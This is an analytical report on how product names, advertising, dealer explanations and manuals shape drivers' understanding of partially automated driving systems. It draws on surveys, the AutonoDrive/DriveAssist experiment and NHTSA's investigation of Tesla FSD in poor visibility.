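Adding "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving cut the share of people who thought the system needed no attention from 12 per cent to 4. The share who thought it needed some attention rose from 32 to 39, and the share with the right answer rose only from 33 to 36. The total share who were wrong stayed at 44 per cent, so most of the change was from a very dangerous belief to a less dangerous one.

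The everyday meaning of "supervised" may explain this. A parent can supervise homework from across the room, and a manager supervises staff without watching them every second. Someone who reads the word this way will think she should keep an eye on the car, which is less than a Level 2 system requires.

The word made a clearer difference when Moss and colleagues asked about particular activities. The next table shows the percentage of people who thought the person in the driver's seat could do each activity with the system on.

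| Activity | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Autopilot | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take hands off the wheel | 32 | 22 | 35 | 22 |
| Watch TV on the car's screen | 18 | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Use a hand-held phone | 18 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Sleep or drink alcohol | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With "(Supervised)" in the name, about a third fewer people thought they could use a phone or take their hands off the wheel. That is a worthwhile improvement from one extra word, but 12 per cent of the public still thought they could use a phone and another 26 per cent didn't know.

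"Co-pilot" did about as well as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and much better than "Autopilot" on the question about taking hands off the wheel. This fits the idea that people reason from categories, since a co-pilot works alongside another pilot. However, Moss and colleagues asked what the person is "allowed to" do with Autopilot and what she "can" do with the others. A person might well think that she can physically let go of the wheel but isn't allowed to.

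The order of the questions also makes the effect of "(Supervised)" uncertain. Everyone answered about both versions of the name, and the version with "(Supervised)" always came second. People who had just answered about Full Self-Driving would have noticed the added word and might have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. Others might have repeated their first answer to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect. An American buyer sees only the longer name, so a better test would show each person one version, chosen at random.

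From 7 January 2027, UK law will bar businesses from using eight terms to promote vehicles that lack authorisation as self-driving, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists "self-driving" among the protected terms, but not "Autopilot". According to CCAV's consultation, a note about human supervision would not excuse the use of a protected term.

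### The confident but mistaken

Moss and colleagues call people who kept giving wrong answers "The Confident but Mistaken" and those who kept saying they didn't know "The Unsure". The Confident but Mistaken say they understand the technology well, but often misjudge what the systems can do or what the driver must do. They are more likely to be men, aged 16 to 34, with degrees and professional jobs, and to live in London. The Unsure are more likely to be women, aged 55 to 75, or people without a driving licence.

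People who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature were more likely than other drivers to be wrong about the attention that Full Self-Driving requires (52 against 38 per cent). The gap was about as large for Autopilot (50 against 34 per cent) and BlueCruise (33 against 17 per cent). People with experience were also more than twice as likely to think that they could watch TV while using Full Self-Driving.

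The survey is weak evidence that using these systems makes drivers complacent. Moss and colleagues counted people as experienced if they had driven with any of twelve features. The twelve included blind-spot detection, traffic-sign recognition and night vision, none of which steers the car. The list did not name any Level 2 system. Most of the "experienced" group may never have used anything like Full Self-Driving.

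Drivers who have used simpler features may have generalised from them. A driver whose car has often braked or parked well may conclude that she understands car automation, and then feel able to answer a question about a system she has never used. For each feature, at least 79 per cent of the people who had driven with it said they understood it very or fairly well. A driver with no such experience would have less reason to guess. This would explain why experience is associated with wrong answers, even if it doesn't make anyone's beliefs about a familiar system less accurate.

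Age also explains some of the gap. People aged 16 to 34 were more likely than average to have experience (73 per cent against 58) and more likely to be wrong about Full Self-Driving (57 per cent against 44). If young people make up the same share of drivers as of the whole sample, age alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between people with and without experience, compared with the actual gap of 14. Sex, income and education could account for more of the gap, but Moss and colleagues report comparisons on only one characteristic at a time, so their figures don't show how much of it is due to experience itself.

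Some of the most alarming figures come from very few people. A fifth of those who said they knew "a great deal" about self-driving cars thought that the driver could sleep or drink alcohol with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on. Only 3 per cent of the sample, roughly 65 people, claimed to know that much, so the fifth is about 13 people. In an online survey, a few people who click "true" without reading could produce this result, and they might also claim to know a great deal and to have driven with every feature on the list.

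So the label describes a pattern across many questions more than a type of person. Moss and colleagues didn't ask people how sure they were of each answer. They recommend follow-up interviews about where members of the group get their information and why they are confident. Until someone does those interviews, it is reasonable to think that people who feel well informed are at least as likely as others to misjudge a system from its name, but less reasonable to conclude that their experience is the cause.

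### How much of the error comes from the name

The 44 per cent error rate probably makes the public look worse informed than it is, because of how Moss and colleagues scored the answers. One answer they marked wrong says that the driver must pay "some attention" and be ready to take over in some situations. A driver using a Level 2 system does need to be ready to take over, but to be ready she must watch the road all the time. A careful driver might still choose this answer, because the only alternative that mentions full attention also describes her as "fully in control", an odd description of someone whose car is steering itself. If only "no attention" counts as an error, the rate falls to 12 per cent for Full Self-Driving and to between 4 and 7 per cent for the other names. Moss and colleagues also caution that their "correct" answers may not match the legal position.

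People also make mistakes about systems with modest names. Moss and colleagues described ordinary Cruise Control as a system that maintains a set speed, and 27 per cent of people still gave a wrong answer about how much attention it needs. The figure was the same for Adaptive Cruise Control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front. Branding did not cause these errors, so some of the 44 per cent who were wrong about Full Self-Driving would presumably have been wrong whatever the system was called.

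Those two questions included a description, which may have helped people answer correctly. Of those who gave an answer about Cruise Control, 30 per cent were wrong, against almost half for BlueCruise, which had only its name. Cruise control is much more familiar, so this is far from proof that one sentence of description helps people more than a modest brand name. The next survey could easily test this by giving half of its respondents a sentence about what BlueCruise does.

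The effect of a product's name is harder to separate from the fame of its brand. Moss and colleagues asked the people who believed that self-driving cars were on sale to name a brand, and 53 per cent named Tesla without prompting. Their answers about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving may come from years of news about Tesla as well as from the names themselves. The many people who didn't know what BlueCruise requires may never have heard of it. Some of the difference in answers may therefore be due to the companies rather than to what the systems are called. Teoh's interviewers left out the makers' names, but they couldn't stop people from recognising Autopilot. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing a brand, as they did in an experiment with a system called AutonoDrive.

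There is still fairly good evidence that names have some effect of their own. Adding "(Supervised)" changed people's answers about a system from the same company, so Tesla's fame can't explain the difference, although the order of the questions might explain part of it. The results for Autopark and the Automated Lane Keeping System also support this, since neither term is tied to one famous brand. The size of the effect for any particular name remains unclear.

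### What owners know

Manufacturers can reply that most of the people in these surveys don't own the cars. Owners get a manual and can practise with the system, so a non-owner's guess about a name may be a poor guide to how the system is used. Tesla made a version of this argument in 2016, after Germany's motor transport authority suggested that "Autopilot" was misleading. According to Autoblog's *Tesla runs a survey to prove the "Autopilot" name is not misleading* (2016), the company commissioned a third-party survey of its German owners. Ninety-eight per cent said they understood that the driver must stay in control at all times, and at least 93 per cent correctly answered the other questions about Autopilot's features and requirements.

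This is consistent with the surveys of the public, because a name can mislead people unfamiliar with the car while instructions correct the beliefs of most who buy it. If so, the surveys mainly show what buyers expect before anyone explains the system to them. That expectation can affect whether they buy the car or pay extra for the software, even if they later learn the truth.

The owners' survey is less reassuring about what happens on the road. Tesla commissioned it to defend the name, and its main question was about what the driver is expected to do. An owner can know this and still look at her phone because she overestimates the car. If the survey's 2 per cent held for Full Self-Driving's 1.7 million paying users, 34,000 of them would misunderstand their duty. Surveys of what owners do at the wheel, such as one by IIHS, bear more directly on safety than surveys of what they know.

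Instructions also help only the people who take them in. In research that CCAV cites, an advanced driving instructor said that drivers "rarely engage fully with the manufacturer's instructions". Spouses, children and people who borrow or rent the car may get no instructions, and the name on the screen may be most of what they know about the system. Those who do read the manual have to unlearn what the name suggested. In 2020 Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, found that the Tesla Model 3's handbook described the system's limits correctly, but called the system's name "inappropriate" because it suggested full automation.

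Some authorities have not accepted that instructions make up for the name. According to Fortune, a German court ruled in July 2020 that the Autopilot branding was misleading. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records a similar finding about "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

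## How advertising and sales descriptions change drivers' beliefs

Unlike a product's name, an advertisement, a brochure or a salesperson can describe the whole system, including its limits. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested whether the tone of a description still affects people's beliefs when they have been told the system's limits.

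### One system, two descriptions

Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car before. All of them used the same 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, and the researchers covered its badges. For half the drivers, the researchers called the system "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. For the others, they called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Within each half, 15 drivers read a printed guide, 15 watched a video of about seven minutes, and 15 rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system on a motorway. The researchers assigned drivers to the six groups at random.

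They adapted both sets of materials from Cadillac's own guide and sales brochure.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | The future of driving is "hands-free" | The future of driving is "self-driving" |
| Photograph | Driver's hands on her lap, near the wheel | Driver smiling, hands behind her head |
| Voice in the video | Neutral, with stress on the limits | Energetic, but fast and flat on the limits |
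| Driver in the video | Adjusts the climate control with one hand | Unscrews a water bottle with both hands and drinks |
| Demonstration | Researcher keeps his hands near the wheel and his foot near the pedals | Researcher throws up his hands, moves his foot away and vouches for the system |

Many of the differences in wording were slight. DriveAssist drivers were told that it was "extremely important" to pay attention, while AutonoDrive drivers were told that it was "important". DriveAssist was described as reducing the need to "frequently steer", and AutonoDrive as reducing the need to steer and taking "the stress out of driving".

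Singer and Jenness are a little generous in saying that neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information. In their introduction, they reserve the term "self-driving" for Level 3 and above, yet the AutonoDrive slogan used it for a Level 2 system. The DriveAssist passage on paying attention also included an instruction not to use a hand-held device, which the matching AutonoDrive passage left out. The experiment therefore tests mostly, but not only, the effect of emphasis.

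### What drivers believed before they drove

After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. The two groups understood their responsibilities almost equally well, but differed in what they knew about the car's capabilities.

Singer and Jenness asked drivers whether the system would control the car's speed and keep it in its lane without help in 18 situations. AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident that it would in seven of them, including a toll booth with a 10 mph limit, which the system could not handle. The researchers also asked whether the car would act to avoid a collision in eight other situations, and AutonoDrive drivers were more confident in all eight. The table shows the percentage of each group who thought the system would probably or definitely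 handle the situation, before and after they drove.

| Situation | DriveAssist, before | AutonoDrive, before | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alongside starts moving into your lane | 4 | 42 | 18 | 49 |
| Slower motorcycle ahead | 53 | 82 | 76 | 80 |
| Car in front brakes hard | 64 | 84 | 80 | 96 |
| Road worker standing in your lane | 16 | 27 | 20 | 29 |
| Set speed too high for a tight curve | 27 | 56 | 62 | 67 |
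| Badly faded lane lines | 9 | 13 | 0 | 20 |
| Heavy rain | 7 | 0 | 13 | 11 |
| Heavy snow | 4 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

The largest gap between the two groups concerned a car moving over from the next lane. Both groups had been taught that the system responds only to vehicles in front, though the DriveAssist materials emphasised this more. AutonoDrive drivers were still more likely to believe that it also responds to vehicles behind and beside the car. Even after driving the car, only 44 per cent of them knew that it does not respond to vehicles at its sides, compared with 84 per cent of DriveAssist drivers.

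Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Singer and Jenness found significant differences on 15 of 26 questions, whereas chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But some of these differences are between "probably will not" and "definitely will not". The two groups' answers differed clearly on whether the car would avoid a deer walking towards the lane, yet only 13 per cent of AutonoDrive drivers and 7 per cent of DriveAssist drivers expected it to.

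The AutonoDrive materials didn't raise confidence in everything. Singer and Jenness write that the non-significant differences were all in the same direction, but five were in the opposite direction when measured by the share of drivers who expected the system to cope. Those five include heavy rain and heavy snow, which no AutonoDrive driver expected the system to handle before the drive. People may already know that bad weather is hard for cars, and may have weaker beliefs about which directions a car can sense in.

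The AutonoDrive drivers' greater confidence was sometimes justified, since the system does slow down for traffic it detects ahead. But they were also more confident in situations the car would not handle. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution. A single question about trust would not have revealed most of this, because the two groups hardly differed in how much they trusted the system to maintain lane position and speed.

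Singer and Jenness also asked whether drivers would be more willing to do various other things at the wheel with the system than without it. For a hand-held phone call, 45 per cent of AutonoDrive drivers said yes, compared with 13 per cent of DriveAssist drivers. For eating, the figures were 65 and 27 per cent. The missing sentence about hand-held devices may explain some of the first gap, but it can't explain the second. Many of these drivers felt freer to do things that could distract them, even though nearly all had just said that they must watch the road.

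### After half an hour on a dry motorway

Each driver then took the Cadillac along 31 miles of motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. Over the first stretch the researchers analysed, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for DriveAssist drivers. Over all four stretches, the figures were 88 and 77 per cent. AutonoDrive drivers also kept their feet away from the pedals 70 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for DriveAssist drivers.

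Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so none of this was misuse. But it shows that the descriptions affected drivers' behaviour as well as their answers on a form. A driver with her hands behind her head also needs longer to reach the wheel.

Near the end of the eastbound leg, the system reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice. It beeped and flashed a red light on the steering wheel. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to grasp the wheel, but about a fifth took more than four seconds, and the slowest took 12. A car at 60 mph travels about 107 metres in four seconds.

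Singer and Jenness found no significant difference between the shares of DriveAssist and AutonoDrive drivers who needed more than four seconds to take the wheel. More AutonoDrive drivers needed over five seconds, 23 per cent compared with 6 per cent, but in this small sample those figures probably represent about eight people and two. The test was also weak because researchers often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short, and some drivers may have waited for the expert beside them to react. The system had also handed back control to some drivers earlier in the trip, perhaps because of low sun.

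The drive made people more confident, even about situations they hadn't experienced. The researchers ran sessions only in dry daylight, yet the share of AutonoDrive drivers who thought the system would cope with heavy rain rose from 0 to 11 per cent, and the share for heavy snow rose by the same amount. Each rise represents only five of 45 people, and the result for rain was barely significant. But every significant change in the 18 control situations, in either group, was towards more confidence. Singer and Jenness suggest that a generally good impression of the system made drivers more confident about situations the drive hadn't tested.

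Half an hour of easy driving brought the drivers who had heard the cautious DriveAssist description closer to the beliefs of those who had heard the flattering AutonoDrive one. The groups differed significantly in all eight collision situations before the drive and in only three afterwards. DriveAssist drivers became more confident in five of the eight, while AutonoDrive drivers' answers did not change significantly in any, so the narrower gap does not show that experience corrected the sales pitch. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the system would slow down for the tight curve also rose, from 27 to 62 per cent.

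A longer drive with a few failures might have had the opposite effect, and one short trip on a quiet road cannot show how long the difference between the groups lasts. The researchers changed the name, words, pictures and tone together, so the experiment cannot show which part of the description mattered most. They also had no group that received neutral materials, so they couldn't tell whether AutonoDrive had raised confidence or DriveAssist had lowered it. The sample of 90 drivers was far too small to study crashes.

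Drivers in all six groups used the system for 92 or 93 per cent of the route, and DriveAssist drivers enjoyed it about as much as the others did, which should reassure companies that worry about frank descriptions. However, the researchers had asked everyone to use the system as much as they could, and didn't ask whether anyone would pay for it.

### A trust-raising introduction in a simulator

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found a clearer effect on take-overs. Their 40 participants spent 17 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while doing another task. Beforehand, one group received an introduction designed to raise trust and the other received one designed to lower it. According to Realtime Technologies (2019), a simulator company, the two versions were nearly identical except that the one designed to lower trust reminded people of what could go wrong.

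People in the trust-raised group looked less at the road and more at the other task. They were also less likely to step in when it was unclear whether the car was driving safely, according to Singer and Jenness's summary of the study. When the car met an obstacle it could not avoid by itself, the trust-raised group took an average of 1.15 seconds longer to take over, which at 120 km/h is about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did.

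The harm came from the slow take-overs, since a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away. Körber and colleagues could test this better than Singer and Jenness because a simulator lets researchers stage an emergency and let the driver respond. But people may also take risks in a simulator that they would not take on a road. There were only six crashes, but they fit with the longer take-over times and longer glances.

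Neither experiment used a television commercial, and both gave people much more careful instruction than most buyers get. Participants in Washington had to read the full guide or watch the whole video. An ordinary buyer may see the smiling driver and never read the paragraph on limits, so real advertising could have a larger effect. It could also have a smaller one, because people half-watch advertisements and are used to discounting them.

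### What salespeople explain, and when

The on-road demonstration in Washington was the part of the experiment most like a test drive with a salesperson, and its results suggest that watching a system work for six miles may build confidence faster than knowledge. Drivers who saw the demonstration found it more useful for learning to switch the system on than others found the video. But only 70 per cent of them knew that the system steers only on limited-access motorways, compared with 97 per cent of those who read the guide or watched the video. The demonstration group also kept their feet away from the pedals the most and were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds at the handoff.

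That demonstrator followed a script, which real salespeople generally don't. In the spring of 2016, Hillary Abraham and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology visited 18 dealerships around Boston on what GBH's *Do you know what your car does* (2017) calls a mock shopping trip. They asked the first salesperson they met about six features, including adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Consumerist's *Car Dealers Aren't Great At Explaining New Safety Features To Buyers* (2017) reports that of 17 salespeople, six gave thorough explanations, seven gave satisfactory ones and four gave poor ones. Some gave wrong information about safety-critical systems. MIT News quotes Abraham blaming poor training, high staff turnover and the prospect of extra work after the sale.

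This study was small, covered one city ten years ago, and mostly involved features simpler than a Level 2 system. Training seems more common now. For the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), researchers telephoned 26 American dealerships and interviewed ten salespeople, nine of whom said they had received training on driver assistance. Most of the training was online modules from the manufacturer, and salespeople who let their certification lapse usually could not keep selling new cars.

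The content of that training is less reassuring. Salespeople said it covered how the features work, which versions of a car include them, how to sell them and how to make customers comfortable with them. Only one mentioned that it stresses the driver's duty to pay attention. The others may have learned this too without mentioning it, but salespeople who agree to such an interview are probably better informed than those who hang up. A course that a manufacturer writes for its sales force is also meant to sell the features as well as explain them, and a customer can be comfortable with a feature without understanding it.

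A longer explanation from a salesperson doesn't necessarily leave buyers knowing more. In IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers*, used-car buyers were more likely than new-car buyers to say that the salesperson had discussed the assistance features at length and demonstrated them on a test drive, yet they understood the features less well. New-car buyers were more likely to have heard specifics, such as how to change the settings or when adaptive cruise control is useful. IIHS concludes that sellers of used cars may be giving information that is not very helpful. Used-car buyers might also have been less interested to begin with.

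Norwegian dealers commonly go through driver assistance systems with customers, but most thoroughly when they hand over the car (Uhlving and Blom, 2025, *What kind of information do car buyers receive about driver assistance systems*). By then the customer has chosen the car and its options, so a thorough briefing can still make her a safer driver but can't affect what she buys. In the Netherlands, the Dutch Safety Board found in 2019 that dealers paid too little attention, even at handover, to how the systems work and what their limits are. Customers often did not hear about later software updates either (NL Times, 2019). In a more recent British survey by the technology firm DG Cities, 40 per cent of respondents said they had received too little information when they bought the car (Autocar, *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens*).

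### News, videos and "autonowashing"

Many buyers have formed an impression of automated driving before they speak to a dealer. Singer and Jenness's advertisement for volunteers plainly described a car that could control its speed and stay in its lane without the driver touching the wheel or pedals. Their staff noticed that many people still arrived expecting something closer to Level 3 or above. This is anecdotal, and the advertisement itself may have encouraged that expectation, but people had probably also picked it up elsewhere. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues count newspapers, magazines and videos among the important sources of information about automated cars.

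Online videos are a particular problem because anybody can make one. Researchers for the National Academies searched YouTube for teaching material on driver assistance and found people demonstrating the systems unsafely, for example by filming while they drove on open roads. Viewers see the system working and the driver unharmed. Someone whose demonstration ended in a crash would be less likely to post it as a guide, so viewers get a biased sample of what happens when people drive like that.

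Liza Dixon named this kind of exaggeration in *Autonowashing* (2020). Gizmodo quotes her definition of the word as the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and its "actual technical capabilities and human supervision needs". The word is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental efforts to seem cleaner than it is. Dixon told The Next Web (2020) that carmakers do something similar when they bend technical terms to oversell their cars. Legal scholars also use the word, including Robertson (2024), who discusses it under the heading "Deceptive Automation".

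The comparison with greenwashing is useful but understates the danger. Someone who buys a detergent because of a misleading green label wastes some money and does the environment less good than she hoped. A driver who believes an exaggerated description of what her car can do may act on it every day, including at 70 mph.

Dixon's definition also combines a gap about capabilities with a gap about supervision, though one can occur without the other. In Washington, the AutonoDrive materials created the first gap and almost none of the second. A regulator who tested only whether buyers know they must watch the road would have passed both sets of materials.

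The word also suggests a deliberate cover-up, but exaggeration can have more ordinary causes. For *Designing for calibrated trust*, Valentine, Smit and Kim (2021) interviewed 16 experts on mobility and automation and concluded that poor communication begins inside the company. Engineers and data scientists struggle to explain a system's limits to colleagues in other departments, including marketing. A copywriter who doesn't know that the car ignores vehicles beside it can't warn anyone about it. Valentine and colleagues recommend that companies tell users what the system is for, where its limits lie and what the user must do. They write that companies mostly overlook the third.

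### How marketing misleads without lying

The Washington experiment suggests that checking each sentence against the engineering would not be enough to stop advertisements from misleading people, because even accurate sentences leave readers to infer a lot.

Emphasis is one reason. People remember only part of what they hear, and they use a speaker's tone to judge which part matters. The AutonoDrive narrator hurried through the limits in a flat voice, as an announcer does with the small print in a radio commercial, so viewers could reasonably treat them as a formality and ignore them.

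Advertisers can use pictures to imply claims without stating them. A photograph of a driver with her hands behind her head is accurate if the car was steering itself at the time. But it is almost no evidence of reliability, because the same photograph could be taken whether the system fails once an hour or once a year. A viewer is more likely to conclude that relaxing is normal and that the company, which knows the car best, sees no harm in it.

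People also draw conclusions that go beyond what they were shown. No AutonoDrive material stated that the car would react to a vehicle moving over from the next lane, yet 42 per cent of those drivers expected it to. A human driver who can stay in a lane can also see the car alongside, so it is natural to assume the same of a machine that an enthusiastically worded guide calls self-driving. The AutonoDrive guide also stated that the system "knows the position of your car up to 1.5 miles ahead". A reader might well think the car can see hazards a mile and a half away, but knowing a position on a map doesn't involve seeing hazards.

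Vague words have a similar effect. In a review for the National Academies, researchers found that 56 per cent of the materials they examined on adaptive cruise control contained something that could confuse a driver. One example is the claim that the system keeps a "safe distance". A distance that is safe on a dry road is too short on a wet one, and the driver may assume that the car adjusts for this.

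Promises about future software are harder still to check. A company that sells an option based on what it will do next year has made no false statement about what the car does today. But a buyer who has paid for a car that will soon drive itself has some reason to think it nearly can already, and to treat the need for supervision as a legal technicality. None of the experiments above tested this, but it seems likely, especially when the forecast comes from the head of the company, as with Elon Musk's prediction of unsupervised driving everywhere next year. If the date slips, the buyer will already have had months to drive while relying on the forecast.

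The emphasis, pictures and promises in advertising mostly lead people to trust a car too much, though they could in principle make people too cautious. Sellers pay for the advertising, and they earn money when someone buys the car. The harm and losses from overtrust come later, and sellers don't bear all of them. Some fall on drivers, insurers, and people in other cars or crossing the road.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive to use flattering descriptions can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 shoppers would buy the system after reading a frank description, and 360 would buy it after reading a flattering one. At a profit of $2,000 per sale, the flattering description earns the company an extra $120,000. Suppose it also makes owners slightly careless, adding $500 per owner in expected crash losses, or $180,000 in all. If the company pays a tenth of those losses, it is still $102,000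 better off, while others bear the remaining $162,000. The company would earn more from the frank description only if it had to pay more than two-thirds of the crash losses.

Companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. Courts and regulators can make them pay more of the resulting costs, and exaggeration can damage a product's reputation. In a simulator study of adaptive cruise control that Singer and Jenness describe, Beggiato and Krems gave some drivers a description that left out the system's problems. Those drivers began with high trust, but after three trips they trusted the system less than drivers who had received accurate or overly negative descriptions. This loss of trust should concern a company that depends on repeat customers or monthly subscriptions. The risk is smaller if the system's weaknesses rarely show up in ordinary driving, as on the quiet motorway in Washington, where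 drivers who had heard the flattering description were as confident after the drive as before it.

Advertising can inflate drivers' trust in a car without anyone at the company intending it. A marketing department that tests several advertisements and keeps the ones that sell the most cars will tend to keep those that raise trust, whether or not the car deserves it. Crashes are rare and happen months or years after the sale, so they barely affect the sales figures the department uses to choose advertisements.

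## Telling drivers about weaknesses such as rain and city traffic

If flattering descriptions make drivers expect too much, one remedy is to tell them what the car does badly. Drivers can use that information only if they recognise the weakness on the road, so it helps to know how typical weaknesses arise.

### How weather, worn paint and junctions cause failures

Driving software picks out a lane line or a lorry from differences in brightness and colour across a camera image. Water drops in front of the lens blur edges, and a wet road at night can reflect headlights so strongly that white paint no longer stands out. Low sun can overexpose part of the image, so that a white van there looks the same as the sky behind it. Fog scatters light, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. If an object 100 metres away keeps 5 per cent of its contrast, one at 50 metres keeps about 22 per cent.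 The system therefore loses distant vehicles first, even though it needs to detect them early.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) approaches a stopped vehicle. If the cameras detect the vehicle at 150 metres, the car is five seconds away. If fog cuts that distance to 50 metres, the car is 1.7 seconds away. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, so the car will hit the vehicle even if it brakes at once. A careful human would have slowed down on entering the fog, but the system may not. Tesla warns on the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that FSD may drive too fast for rain, fog, snow or ice.

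A lane-centring system steers by measuring how far the car is from the lane lines. If the lines are faded, it may stop steering while the cruise control still maintains the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The driver has to notice that the steering has stopped. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, describe the same partial handover in sharp bends.

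City driving is hard mostly because the car has to predict what other road users will do. If each of them might carry on, slow down or turn, three cars ahead on a motorway give 27 combinations, while eight drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around a junction give 6,561. Software can ignore most of these, but not the one in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. People also react to each other and to the car, so the software can't predict their movements separately. It must also read the signals and work out who has priority. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate, ongoing investigation into how FSD handles traffic signals, signs and lane markings.

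A system that usually handles junctions correctly can be harder to supervise than one that doesn't attempt them. A driver soon learns that basic lane-keeping won't turn left, but she may take months to learn that a more capable system sometimes misjudges a left turn across fast traffic.

### What NHTSA found in fog, dust and glare

NHTSA began investigating FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

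Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Investigators learned from Tesla's answers about other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

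An alert that late is useless, because drivers in the Washington experiment took almost three seconds on average just to grasp the wheel.

Tesla started work on a better detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated version also failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla had said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the problem with glare. NHTSA has since asked for the test results.

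These findings show that the failure happens, but not how often. Nine crashes among millions of cars can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how far FSD has driven in fog or low sun. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told investigators that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA is looking at six more incidents. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39* that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather or lighting, so they can't provide the rate either.

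The nine crashes are also a poor guide to ordinary rain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear. It notes that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness, and names glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern. NHTSA asks Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Drivers could learn more from those distances than from anything Tesla has published about how much worse the car performs in each condition.

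According to the same letter, the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD (capability knowledge) or that it was up to them to intervene (responsibility knowledge). The agency asked Tesla to list every way it tells customers about limits in poor visibility, and to assess whether customers' expectations match what the system can do. It wanted answers by 12 August.

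In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to account for 15 of its public messages and asked whether they imply more capability than the system has. The letter contains no finding. When somebody posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A post from Tesla's own account stated that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Yet Tesla warns in the manual that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. Whatever NHTSA decides, a driver who sees such posts has reason to discount the manual.

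### Manuals and click-through warnings

Tesla's manual is fairly frank about city driving. The company warns that FSD may not detect pedestrians or cyclists, and that drivers may need to step in at multi-lane turns, in construction zones and on narrow roads with double-parked vehicles. It adds that the list is "only a fraction of the possible scenarios" and that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. Tesla also makes owners responsible for learning the system's limitations, but they can't learn all of them from an incomplete list.

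Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* advises that features "may not work as intended" in heavy rain, in tunnels, in bright light or on sharp curves. This phrase gives drivers little idea of how likely a failure is and doesn't specify what would go wrong. The system might not switch on, or the car might brake for no reason or drive into a stopped van, and a driver would need to prepare differently for each.

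A driver who tries the system in the rain may easily conclude that the warning was only meant to protect the company. In the earlier invented example, the system fails at 5 per cent of demanding events in heavy rain, so the chance of getting through ten of them without a failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Most drivers who faced ten such events would therefore see no failures, even though they should have been steering the car themselves.

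Drivers may not remember even a specific warning when they need it. Some complained to Tesla that their cars braked for no reason in tunnels while cruise control was on. Tesla advised them not to use it there, and the manual already listed tunnels among the places where the feature was "particularly unlikely to operate as intended", according to CarsGuide. Tesla's staff gave one worried driver more detail than the manual did.

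Many drivers never reach the list of a system's weaknesses. Most neither seek nor receive formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026). DeGuzman's *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023) cites a 2008 survey in which 72 per cent of drivers were unaware of the limitations of their adaptive cruise control. It also cites research that puts the owner's manual, along with trial and error, among the most common ways of learning about a system. These findings are compatible, since drivers who use the manual to look up how to switch a feature on may not read about its limitations.

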